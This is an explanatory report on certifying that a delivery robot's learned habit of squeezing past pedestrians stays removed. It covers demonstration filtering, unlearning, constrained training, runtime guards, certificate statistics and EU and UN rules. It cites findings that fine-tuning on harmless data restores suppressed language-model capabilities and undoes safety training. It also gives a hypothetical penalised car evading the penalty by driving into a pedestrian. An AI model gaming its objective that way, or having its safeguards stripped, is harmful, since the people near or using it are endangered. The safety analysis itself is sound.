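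Filtering demonstrations can improve a robot's behaviour as well as its success rate. In a small test by Kuhar and colleagues, a real robot stacked cubes successfully 80% of the time when trained on demonstrations picked by their filter, and 50% of the time when trained on randomly picked ones. The robot trained on random picks sometimes dropped the cube from an unsafe height. But Agia and colleagues found that in the nut-fitting task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

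### How well filtering resists relearning

The evidence on relearning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training text, between 5% and 9% of it depending on the filter and training stage, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then trained the models on hazardous biology documents for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a rival method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics.

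O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this protection extends to every kind of behaviour. Other teams had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

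Squeezing past people looks more like a propensity. A robot that can steer between two parked bicycles already has the skill to squeeze past a person. Even if it was trained on filtered recordings, it might therefore pick up the habit from a modest number of new clips, so the company would have to filter every later batch as well. The filtered language models also used hazardous information effectively when it appeared in the prompt. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be ten seconds of hasty driving by a remote operator just before the policy takes over.

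Later work shows how much the result depends on the test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model trained without the documents relevant to a topic needed 1.5 times as much text to learn it as a model that had unlearned it, and a model trained without the individual offending tokens needed 13 times as much. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that rescaling some weights in the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could erase or reverse their advantage, even though the rescaling left their outputs unchanged.

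*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. The filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to 150,000. Interrupting the original training every 50 steps to make some of the removed documents less probable instead raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

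A developer could try the same with a robot by training it on careful driving and regularly training it against the deleted close passes. In the language model, this also did some harm to performance in biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The closest skill for the robot is steering safely through narrow gaps, which it needs.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with the examples that labellers miss. Its method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted material during training. Labelled bad examples change only that part, and the network has to handle labelled good examples without it. Unlabelled bad examples mostly change the reserved weights too, because the network already uses those weights for similar material. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. When the researchers deliberately left 20% of the Spanish in a bilingual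 model's training data unlabelled, the model learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The model was small and trained on children's stories, and two languages are much easier to separate than safe and unsafe ways of passing a pedestrian.

Filtering can also remove examples the robot needs. The teams that filtered toxic text suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A robot trained without examples of close passes may not recognise one developing or know how to back out of it. Imitating only safe runs doesn't guarantee safety either. Verma and colleagues trained simulated robots this way, and the robots still broke their speed limits.

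The company can reduce this loss by deleting only the unsafe seconds of a recording, or by keeping the scene and replacing the operator's path with a safer one. It should also keep the deleted clips for other uses, such as serving as rejected examples in preference tuning.

### Make the trained policy forget

Unlearning changes a trained network so that it no longer produces a chosen behaviour. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, is dangerous for a robot because it penalises the unwanted actions without training the robot on what to do instead. For example, a car penalised for squeezing past a pedestrian could also avoid the penalty by driving straight into them.

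Ranjan and Polyzou add several restraints in VLA-Forget, their method for robot VLAs. The developer sorts examples into a set to forget, a set to keep, and a boundary set of scenes that resemble the forgotten ones but whose behaviour should stay the same. Training then minimises

L_keep + λ₁ L_features − λ₂ L_forget − λ₃ L_mismatch

where the λs are adjustable weights and π₀ is the original policy:

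- L_keep is the average of −log π(y|x) + β KL(π₀, π) over the examples to keep, where x is the observation and instruction and y is the recorded action. It preserves useful actions.
- L_features is the average squared change in the network's internal visual features, over the examples to keep and the boundary examples.
- L_forget is the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples to forget. Its minus sign makes training raise this error.
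- L_mismatch is the average of KL(π, π₀) over the examples to forget. Training raises this too, which pushes the new policy away from its old responses.

The software edits the vision encoder first, then the projector that passes visual information to the language model, then the upper layers of the language model, which choose the actions. In the vision encoder and projector, it picks a few layers where training to forget the unsafe behaviour would change the weights a lot, and in a different direction from training to keep the other behaviour. In the language model, it picks layers where training to forget would change the weights much more than training to keep. If the policy has not forgotten enough, the software adds another layer. Editing all three parts left a violation rate of 5%, compared with 12% for the vision encoder alone, 15% for the projector alone and 8% for the language model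 alone.

The table compares the method with four others on OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, before and after rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits:

| Method | Tasks completed | Violations | Violations at 8 bits | Violations at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| NPO (based on preference tuning) | 74% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 12% | 16% |
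| SalUn (changes the most relevant weights) | 71% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| SSD (weakens the most relevant weights) | 68% | 17% | 19% | 23% |

Ranjan and Polyzou found that compression made the policy better at reproducing the forgotten actions, whichever forgetting method was used. But SalUn's violation rate fell from 12% to 10% at 4 bits, so a forgetting score can't replace counting unsafe acts. These rates typically vary by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so both SalUn's fall and VLA-Forget's rise from 5% to 8% could be partly chance.

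Compressing a tuned policy to 4-bit weights could bring a removed behaviour back. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so if tuning changes a weight by less than the gap between two values, the weight may round to the same value as before. Preference tuning tends to make small changes to many weights, at least in language models. A company that compresses a robot's tuned policy to run on cheaper hardware should therefore repeat its tests on the compressed version.

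The experiments don't show that VLA-Forget can remove a habit copied from careless people, because the data it was tested on forgetting were slices of benchmarks, such as tasks with a blue object. The method trains small added weights and keeps the original ones frozen, so the edit is easy to undo if it breaks something. But the old policy also remains in full until someone merges the two sets of weights.

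Robots sometimes close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they held the object. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to unlearn this mistake. Their method, SOUL, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the policy's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked five features that were unusually active in runs with the mistake and five that were active in clean successes, each tied to a region of the image. They then trained the policy to weaken the first group and strengthen the second.

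Averaged over two VLAs in simulation, the share of runs with the mistake fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points. Gradient ascent made results worse. With one VLA, it raised the share of runs with the mistake from 70% to 84%, and the robot no longer completed any tasks.

SOUL's improvement has a g of only about 0.9, but task performance also improved, which is rare among these methods. Lee, Park and colleagues did not test whether the mistake returns after retraining.

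Unlearning in language models often fails such a test. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on 400 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%. The paper concludes that the harmful capabilities were only suppressed. It recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, and few robot companies can promise that. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on harmless data.

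### Train the robot under an explicit safety limit

Preference tuning combines speed, comfort and safety into one judgement about which clip is better. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate by searching for the policy with the highest task reward among those whose average safety cost stays below a limit b.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to a simulated household robot. Each violation of a safety rule adds 1 to the cost of a run, and a long collision can count many times. Training alternates between two updates:

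- change the policy to increase (reward − λ × cost)
- change λ to λ + α × (average cost − b), but never below zero, where α is the step size.

λ grows while the robot exceeds its limit, which penalises violations more heavily, and shrinks once the robot is below the limit, which gives task reward more weight.

A robot can't learn to avoid hazards that it never meets in training, so the researchers tried to provoke unsafe acts in 150,000 simulated homes, using a library of 800,000 objects and five kinds of trap: tight corners, obstacles that have moved out of view, crowded fragile objects, objects balanced near an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. On a search task, a robot trained in simple single rooms without these traps had an average safety cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 65%, compared with 1.9 and 87% for a robot trained in the homes with traps.

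The table gives success rates and average safety costs for four kinds of training:

| Task | Imitation only | Reward for the task only | Fixed penalty for violations | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43%, cost 13.5 | 82%, cost 12.4 | 75%, cost 4.8 | 87%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86%, cost 10.3 | 91%, cost 7.1 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 93%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14%, cost 14.0 | 61%, cost 43.4 | 45%, cost 18.2 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

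SafeVLA cut the total cost by 84% compared with training on task reward alone, without lowering the success rate. It set the limit, b, at 20% of the cost under task reward alone, which is about 8.7 for the hardest task. But a robot that breaks a rule eight times in an average run is not safe in the everyday sense. Once the average cost is below the limit, training does little to reduce it further, so whoever sets b decides how many violations to accept.

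The gains shrank under unfamiliar conditions but did not disappear. New colours, lighting and materials together raised the cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 3.2. New colours alone raised the cost of the hardest task from 8.1 or 9.0 in familiar scenes (the paper's tables differ) to 15.3, well above the limit. Tayal and Nambi later measured a similar relative rise in a different navigation test, though from a much higher starting cost.

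Zhang and colleagues also gave the robot tasks that it could not complete. Its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only on task reward, so it stayed cautious even when it failed. In another test, which used five new kinds of violation that GPT-4 suggested, SafeVLA's cost was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for training on task reward alone. This test is weaker than it seems because most of these hazards were not new to the robot. The original rules already covered 95% to 100% of the violations that the new rules caught.

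None of this shows what would happen to a habit learned from people. SafeVLA's starting policy had learned from expert trajectories in a simulator, so its collisions were probably mistakes. The researchers also did not retrain the finished robot to see whether its old behaviour returned. For the delivery robot, the main difficulty would be simulating pedestrians well enough, including children who suddenly change direction.

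### Put a guard between the policy and the motors

A runtime guard is separate software that checks each movement before the motors carry it out. If the policy's command would take the robot too close to someone, the guard slows the robot, stops it or changes its path. The guard works the same way whether the policy learned to squeeze past people from its operators, relearned it in a software update or developed the behaviour without being shown it.

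The rule has to allow for braking and for the pedestrian's own movement. To keep half a metre away from a person who is walking straight towards it, a robot has to start braking at a distance of

0.5 + vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time, a is its braking rate and u is the person's walking speed. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second must start braking 2.7 metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, the distance is 1.3 metres. The guarantee ends when the robot has stopped, since the pedestrian can still walk into it.

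On a pavement two metres wide, this rule would make the robot stop for almost everybody. The company could instead design the guard on the assumption that people keep walking in roughly the same direction. The robot could then pass people normally, but the guard would brake too late for a child who suddenly steps sideways. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example halfway across a road.

A guard also can't react to people it doesn't detect. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of safety violations, collisions with objects the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see made up 38% of the total after imitation learning and 62% after safety training, because other violations had fallen further. A guard that relied on the current forward image would miss many of these collisions, so the delivery robot needs sensors on all sides. These should be separate from the policy's cameras, because rain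 on a shared lens could block the view of both the guard and the policy.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance or speed. The robot might block a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs, or drive between a dog and its owner while staying half a metre from each. Someone has to anticipate each of these hazards and write a separate rule for it.

Each intervention in the guard's log records something the policy tried to do, so a sudden rise after an update may show, before anyone is hurt, that the old habit is returning. Testers should count interventions as attempted close passes. If they count only what the robot did, a policy that still attempts close passes will look safe. If the company later retrains on these logs, it should use the movements that the guard allowed, not the commands it overrode.

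### A choice for the delivery robot

Suppose the fleet meets 50,000 pedestrians a day, 500 of them outside schools. Operators squeezed past in 20% of encounters everywhere, and the company can filter out 95% of those recordings. Preference tuning has a g of 6 on ordinary streets but only 0.5 outside schools, where reviewers saw no clips. The guard misses 1% of attempts on ordinary streets and 10% outside schools, because it has trouble detecting small children. All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that filtering doesn't change g:

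| Training | Daily attempts on ordinary streets | Daily attempts outside schools | Daily attempts that get past the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9,900 | 100 | 109 |
| Filtered demonstrations | 611 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Preference tuning | 31 | 66 | 6.9 |
| Filtering, then preference tuning | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

With the guard in place, filtering and preference tuning leave almost the same number of close passes, but in different places. Tuning works much better than filtering on ordinary streets, but filtering also lowers the rate of close passes where reviewers never looked. Using both leaves far fewer close passes than using either alone.

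The company should install the guard first, since that needs no retraining and protects people during the rest of the work. It should then filter the demonstrations, retrain, and tune the new policy on preferences. Few of the new policy's own clips will show a close pass, so the rejected clips should come from the old policy's rollouts and the deleted recordings. If the company has a realistic simulator, it can add training under a safety limit, setting b according to the number of close passes it is willing to accept rather than a fraction of the current number.

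Unlearning makes sense mainly for a company that bought the weights and never had the demonstrations. The company could use the unlearned policy behind a guard while it looks for a better policy, and test the unlearned policy again after every update or compression.

Even in the best row of the table, the robots make one close pass every two or three days, and about 96% of these happen on streets outside schools. Until the guard detects children more reliably, the company should route its robots away from schools. On the remaining streets, the calculation gives one close pass in about 65 days. That figure depends heavily on the guard's assumed 1% miss rate. The company can check this rate by having people of different heights, including some in wheelchairs, approach a robot on a closed street in daylight, darkness and rain.

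## Decide what a safety certificate can claim

At most, tests can support the claim that one version of a policy, with stated settings and in a stated domain, shows a behaviour at no more than a stated rate. They cannot show that the behaviour is gone, because even the recurrence tests cover only the changes the tester tried.

Each kind of recurrence breaks a different part of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Example for the delivery robot | What can break it |
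|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 12, with 8-bit weights | Retraining for snow, or rounding the weights to 4 bits |
| Settings | Default instruction and sampling, no speed label | A customer's request for haste, or a higher temperature |
| Domain | Listed streets away from schools, without snow | A street of a kind that no reviewer judged |
| Rate | At most 0.062% of encounters, with 95% confidence | A different mix of encounters, such as more crowds |

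If the company retrains the robot, the certificate remains true of release 12, but it does not cover release 13, which the robots on the pavement are now running.

Most certificates need several rates, and the chance of error grows with each one. Suppose a certificate gives 15 rates, one for each condition in a test of settings, and the tester sets an upper limit on each with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 54%. For 95% confidence in all 15 together, the tester needs about 99.7% confidence in each. After 240 clean encounters per condition, this raises each limit from about 1.25% to about 2.4%.

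The company might prefer to certify its retraining procedure so that it can skip testing each new release. Each retrained policy then counts as one trial. If three retrained policies all pass, as many as 63% of future ones could still fail, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the company would need 59 passes in a row, and the result would apply only to retraining on similar data. Testing each release is usually cheaper than certifying the procedure this way.

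A mathematical proof could cover every small change to the robot's inputs, including changes that no tester tried. However, Li and colleagues list this kind of guarantee for a robot's whole trajectory as an open problem. Such a proof would normally apply to only one set of weights, so the company would need a new proof after retraining.

### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

A slow pavement robot probably counts as machinery under EU law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must eliminate hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures, and finally tell users about the remaining risks. An autonomous machine that works outside a protected zone must have devices to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, so a robot on a public pavement must in practice have some kind of guard.

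Under the EU Machinery Regulation, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the phrase could mean only systems that keep learning after deployment, or could include systems whose weights changed during training and then stayed fixed. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so the first reading would exclude them. Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page that tracks the guidance, reported on 11 November 2026 that the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group.

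The words "safety function" may matter more for a suppressed habit. If the company assigns pedestrian protection to a conventional guard and describes the learned policy as navigation, the policy may fall outside this category on either interpretation. A notified body might then never examine it. That would be reasonable if the guard stopped every attempted close pass, but the delivery robot's guard misses about 1% of them.

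If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the regulation requires its technical file to describe, where appropriate, the data, development and testing behind it. But a company could describe 5,000 hours of demonstrations without mentioning that some operators squeezed past people. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. This wording may not cover the return of an old habit, because nobody intends that, although the general duty to identify hazards could still apply.

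The rules on updates depend on who makes the change. When a notified body has certified a design, the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. The certificate lasts at most five years. A customer who modifies the machine takes on the manufacturer's duties only if the modification is "substantial". This means that the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. A customer could therefore retrain the robot so that close passes become ten times as common and still not meet the definition if the robot's guard needed no changes.

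Other parts of the regulation would help an investigator after an incident. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and record changes to its software or configuration. These records would show whether a robot still matched its certificate. A machine can comply with the regulation and still be dangerous, in which case national authorities can order its manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall it.

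The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk AI systems, but they no longer apply directly to machinery. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 and left the detailed requirements for machinery to machinery law. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by that date. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the change as removing overlapping rules while keeping an equivalent level of safety. However, the Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months without these additions.

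The additions could make a suppressed mode harder to overlook. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, and the habits of hurried operators arguably count as such biases. The Act also defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that an AI system can be a safety component even if its developer intended no safety function, as long as its failure would endanger people. One example is software that chooses where to spray farmland and fails to account for people nearby. A navigation policy that squeezes past pedestrians seems similar.

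The policy might still avoid the high-risk rules in two ways. First, the draft guidelines exclude failures that are only a "theoretical possibility", so a company might argue that a mode with a rate near zero does not count. If recurrence tests showed that a small change brought the mode back, they would be good evidence against that argument. Second, the rules apply only to products that need outside assessment, and whether a product needs it again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" and "safety function".

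### Driving rules and industry standards

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor vehicles after deployment. They must also present a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

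One of the drafts sets no single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley. The drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case and monitoring, according to a March 2026 meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An assessor can therefore ask about a suppressed mode, but may not think to. Monitoring could reveal the mode only after it returned, and manufacturers might not have to report a close pass that hurt nobody.

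It is less clear how the UN rules will treat updates. In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics a working group had to address. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The rules may not help the delivery company anyway. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of a UN status report, names delivery robots as a case that may need its own vehicle category in future.

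Industry standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots but not delivery robots on public pavements. It focuses on protective functions, such as limits on speed, force and distance from people, which play the same role as the delivery robot's guard.

Humanoid robots need different protective functions, because a two-legged robot may fall on someone if a guard cuts its power. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. A company that relies on a guard to block a humanoid's unsafe modes must first work out what the robot can safely do instead of stopping.

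UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also uses a safety case. It gives assessors detailed lists of points to consider, including the data used in machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how datasets are specified, checked and maintained. Of these standards, ISO/PAS 8800 is probably the most likely to lead someone to look for careless driving in the demonstrations.

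| Rules | Training data | Residual risk | Software updates | Would they catch a suppressed mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | General description, in some cases | Reduce it, then tell users what remains | Extra approval for some changes to certified designs | Only if the risk assessment includes it |
| AI Act requirements, due in machinery law by August 2028 | Check for biases that affect safety | Must be acceptable | Procedures for managing changes | Possibly, through the data check |
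| UN driving rules | Evidence for the safety case | No unreasonable risk | Monitoring throughout the vehicle's life | If an assessor asks, or after it returns |
| ISO 10218:2025 | No detailed requirements | Assess it and tell users | Reassess after changes | No, but protective functions may block it |
| UL 4600 | Argue that the data are suitable | Argue that it is acceptable | Revise the safety case | If the assessor questions the data |
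| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage datasets throughout their life | Argue that it is low enough | Monitor and reassess | Possibly, through the dataset analysis |

None of these rules specifically requires a company to test whether a behaviour learned from the demonstrations returns after retraining, so the company has to include that test in its own safety argument.

### A safety argument for the delivery robot

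Suppose that the company has filtered its demonstrations, tuned the new policy on preferences, installed a guard and kept its robots away from schools. Its safety argument could have five parts, shown here with invented results:

1. List the hazards. The company labels the unsafe acts in its demonstrations and gives the share of each before and after filtering. Squeezing past people fell from 20% of encounters to about 1.2%. Staff also list hazards that no operator demonstrated, such as stopping in the middle of a road.
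2. Give the residual rate for each condition. In 4,840 encounters on the listed streets, the robot attempted no close passes, so the limit is 0.062%. The company reports steering errors and stalls separately, and gives a separate limit for rain and for darkness.
3. Report the recurrence tests. The preference was weak outside schools, so the certificate excludes them. A trial retraining for snow lowered g from 6 to 4, so the company will test every retrained release. The fastest speed label raised the rate to 1%, so engineers removed that option.
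4. Test the guard independently. An outside engineer arranged 300 approaches by people of different heights, and the guard missed none of them. Its miss rate is therefore probably below 1%.
5. List the changes that void the certificate.

Certification is still possible after an unfavourable recurrence test. In this example, each unfavourable result led to a restriction, an engineering change or a requirement for further tests.

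The main claim combines the limits for the policy and the guard. The robots meet about 49,500 pedestrians a day on the listed streets, so the tests cannot rule out up to 31 attempted close passes a day. If 1% of those get past the guard, one close pass happens about every three days. The company's calculation predicted one in 65 days, but the certificate should give the higher rate because the tests cannot rule it out. Someone outside the company should decide whether that rate is acceptable.

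Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the guard works equally well whenever the policy misbehaves. If half of the attempts happened in heavy rain and the guard missed 10% of those, about 5.5% of all attempts would get past it, or up to 1.7 close passes a day. The tester should check the guard in the conditions where the policy makes the most attempts.

After deployment, the company can use the guard's log to check whether the habit is returning. If the company's calculation is right, the policy will attempt one or two close passes a day. The company could suspend the certificate whenever the log shows eight or more in a day. If attempts are independent, chance alone would cause a suspension about once in 16 years, while a tenfold rise in attempts would reach the threshold on 98% of days. Such a rise would still be within the certified limit, so the company should base the alarm on the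 usual rate rather than on that limit. It also needs a separate alarm for each kind of street.

| Change that voids the certificate | What to test before using the robot again |
|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining or tuning | Rates on all listed streets, and all permitted settings |
| Compressed weights | The same, on the compressed version |
| New instructions, labels or sampling settings | The new setting, alone and with others that raised the rate |
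| New site or season | Both the reference policy and the tuned policy there |
| New sensors, brakes or guard software | The guard, with people approaching the robot |
| Eight or more attempts in a day | Rates on the affected streets, once the company knows the cause |

Several of these changes might not count as substantial modifications under EU machinery rules, particularly if the manufacturer planned them. The company should therefore write them into both the certificate and its contract with anyone who buys the robots.

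### Is good behaviour in the stated domain enough?

There is a case for certifying behaviour alone, as licensing authorities do with human drivers. Driving examiners do not check whether a candidate could drive recklessly, though most experienced drivers could. Authorities instead limit which vehicles a person may drive, police the roads, and revoke licences. A certificate with a limited domain, monitoring and grounds for suspension works similarly.

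A company would also struggle to prove that it had removed an unsafe behaviour, since the control policy trained on filtered data might cost as much to train as the product. A rule against known unsafe behaviours could also reward companies that never checked their recordings for them.

The opposing view is that companies must disclose or remove stored unsafe modes, because the domain and the weights will change. A driver's habits usually change slowly, and one driver's lapse does not spread to thousands of others, whereas a software update can change every robot in a fleet overnight. In language models, retraining on 100 ordinary examples was enough to undo much of the safety training. The company also knows more than its customers do, and a customer who has never heard that the operators squeezed past people has little reason to test for that behaviour after retraining the robot.

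The machinery rules partly support this view, because manufacturers must eliminate hazards through design before turning to protective measures. A company that could have deleted the close passes from its demonstrations, but relied on tuning and a guard, has arguably skipped the first step. The regulation defines a hazard broadly, as a potential source of injury, but it is uncertain whether an authority would apply that definition to a behaviour that almost never appears.

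Which view is more convincing depends on how long people will rely on the certificate and what will change in that time. If the company runs one fixed release on the same streets behind a reliable guard, the robot's behaviour there is nearly all that matters to pedestrians. If a customer retrains the robot every month, each retraining makes the evidence about its behaviour out of date, and a stored habit could make the next release much worse.

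Disclosure is worthwhile in either case and takes little extra work, because the company already needs a list of unsafe modes for its own tests. It can give customers that list, along with each mode's share of the demonstrations, what the company did about it, and the results of the recurrence tests. Requiring proof of removal is harder to justify while there is no established way to provide it for a robot. Regulators could instead require companies to filter their demonstrations where practical, and to treat any unsafe mode the policy learned as still stored unless a comparison with a filtered-data control shows otherwise. Without that comparison, a company could certify a low rate of close passes but could not advertise the habit as removed.
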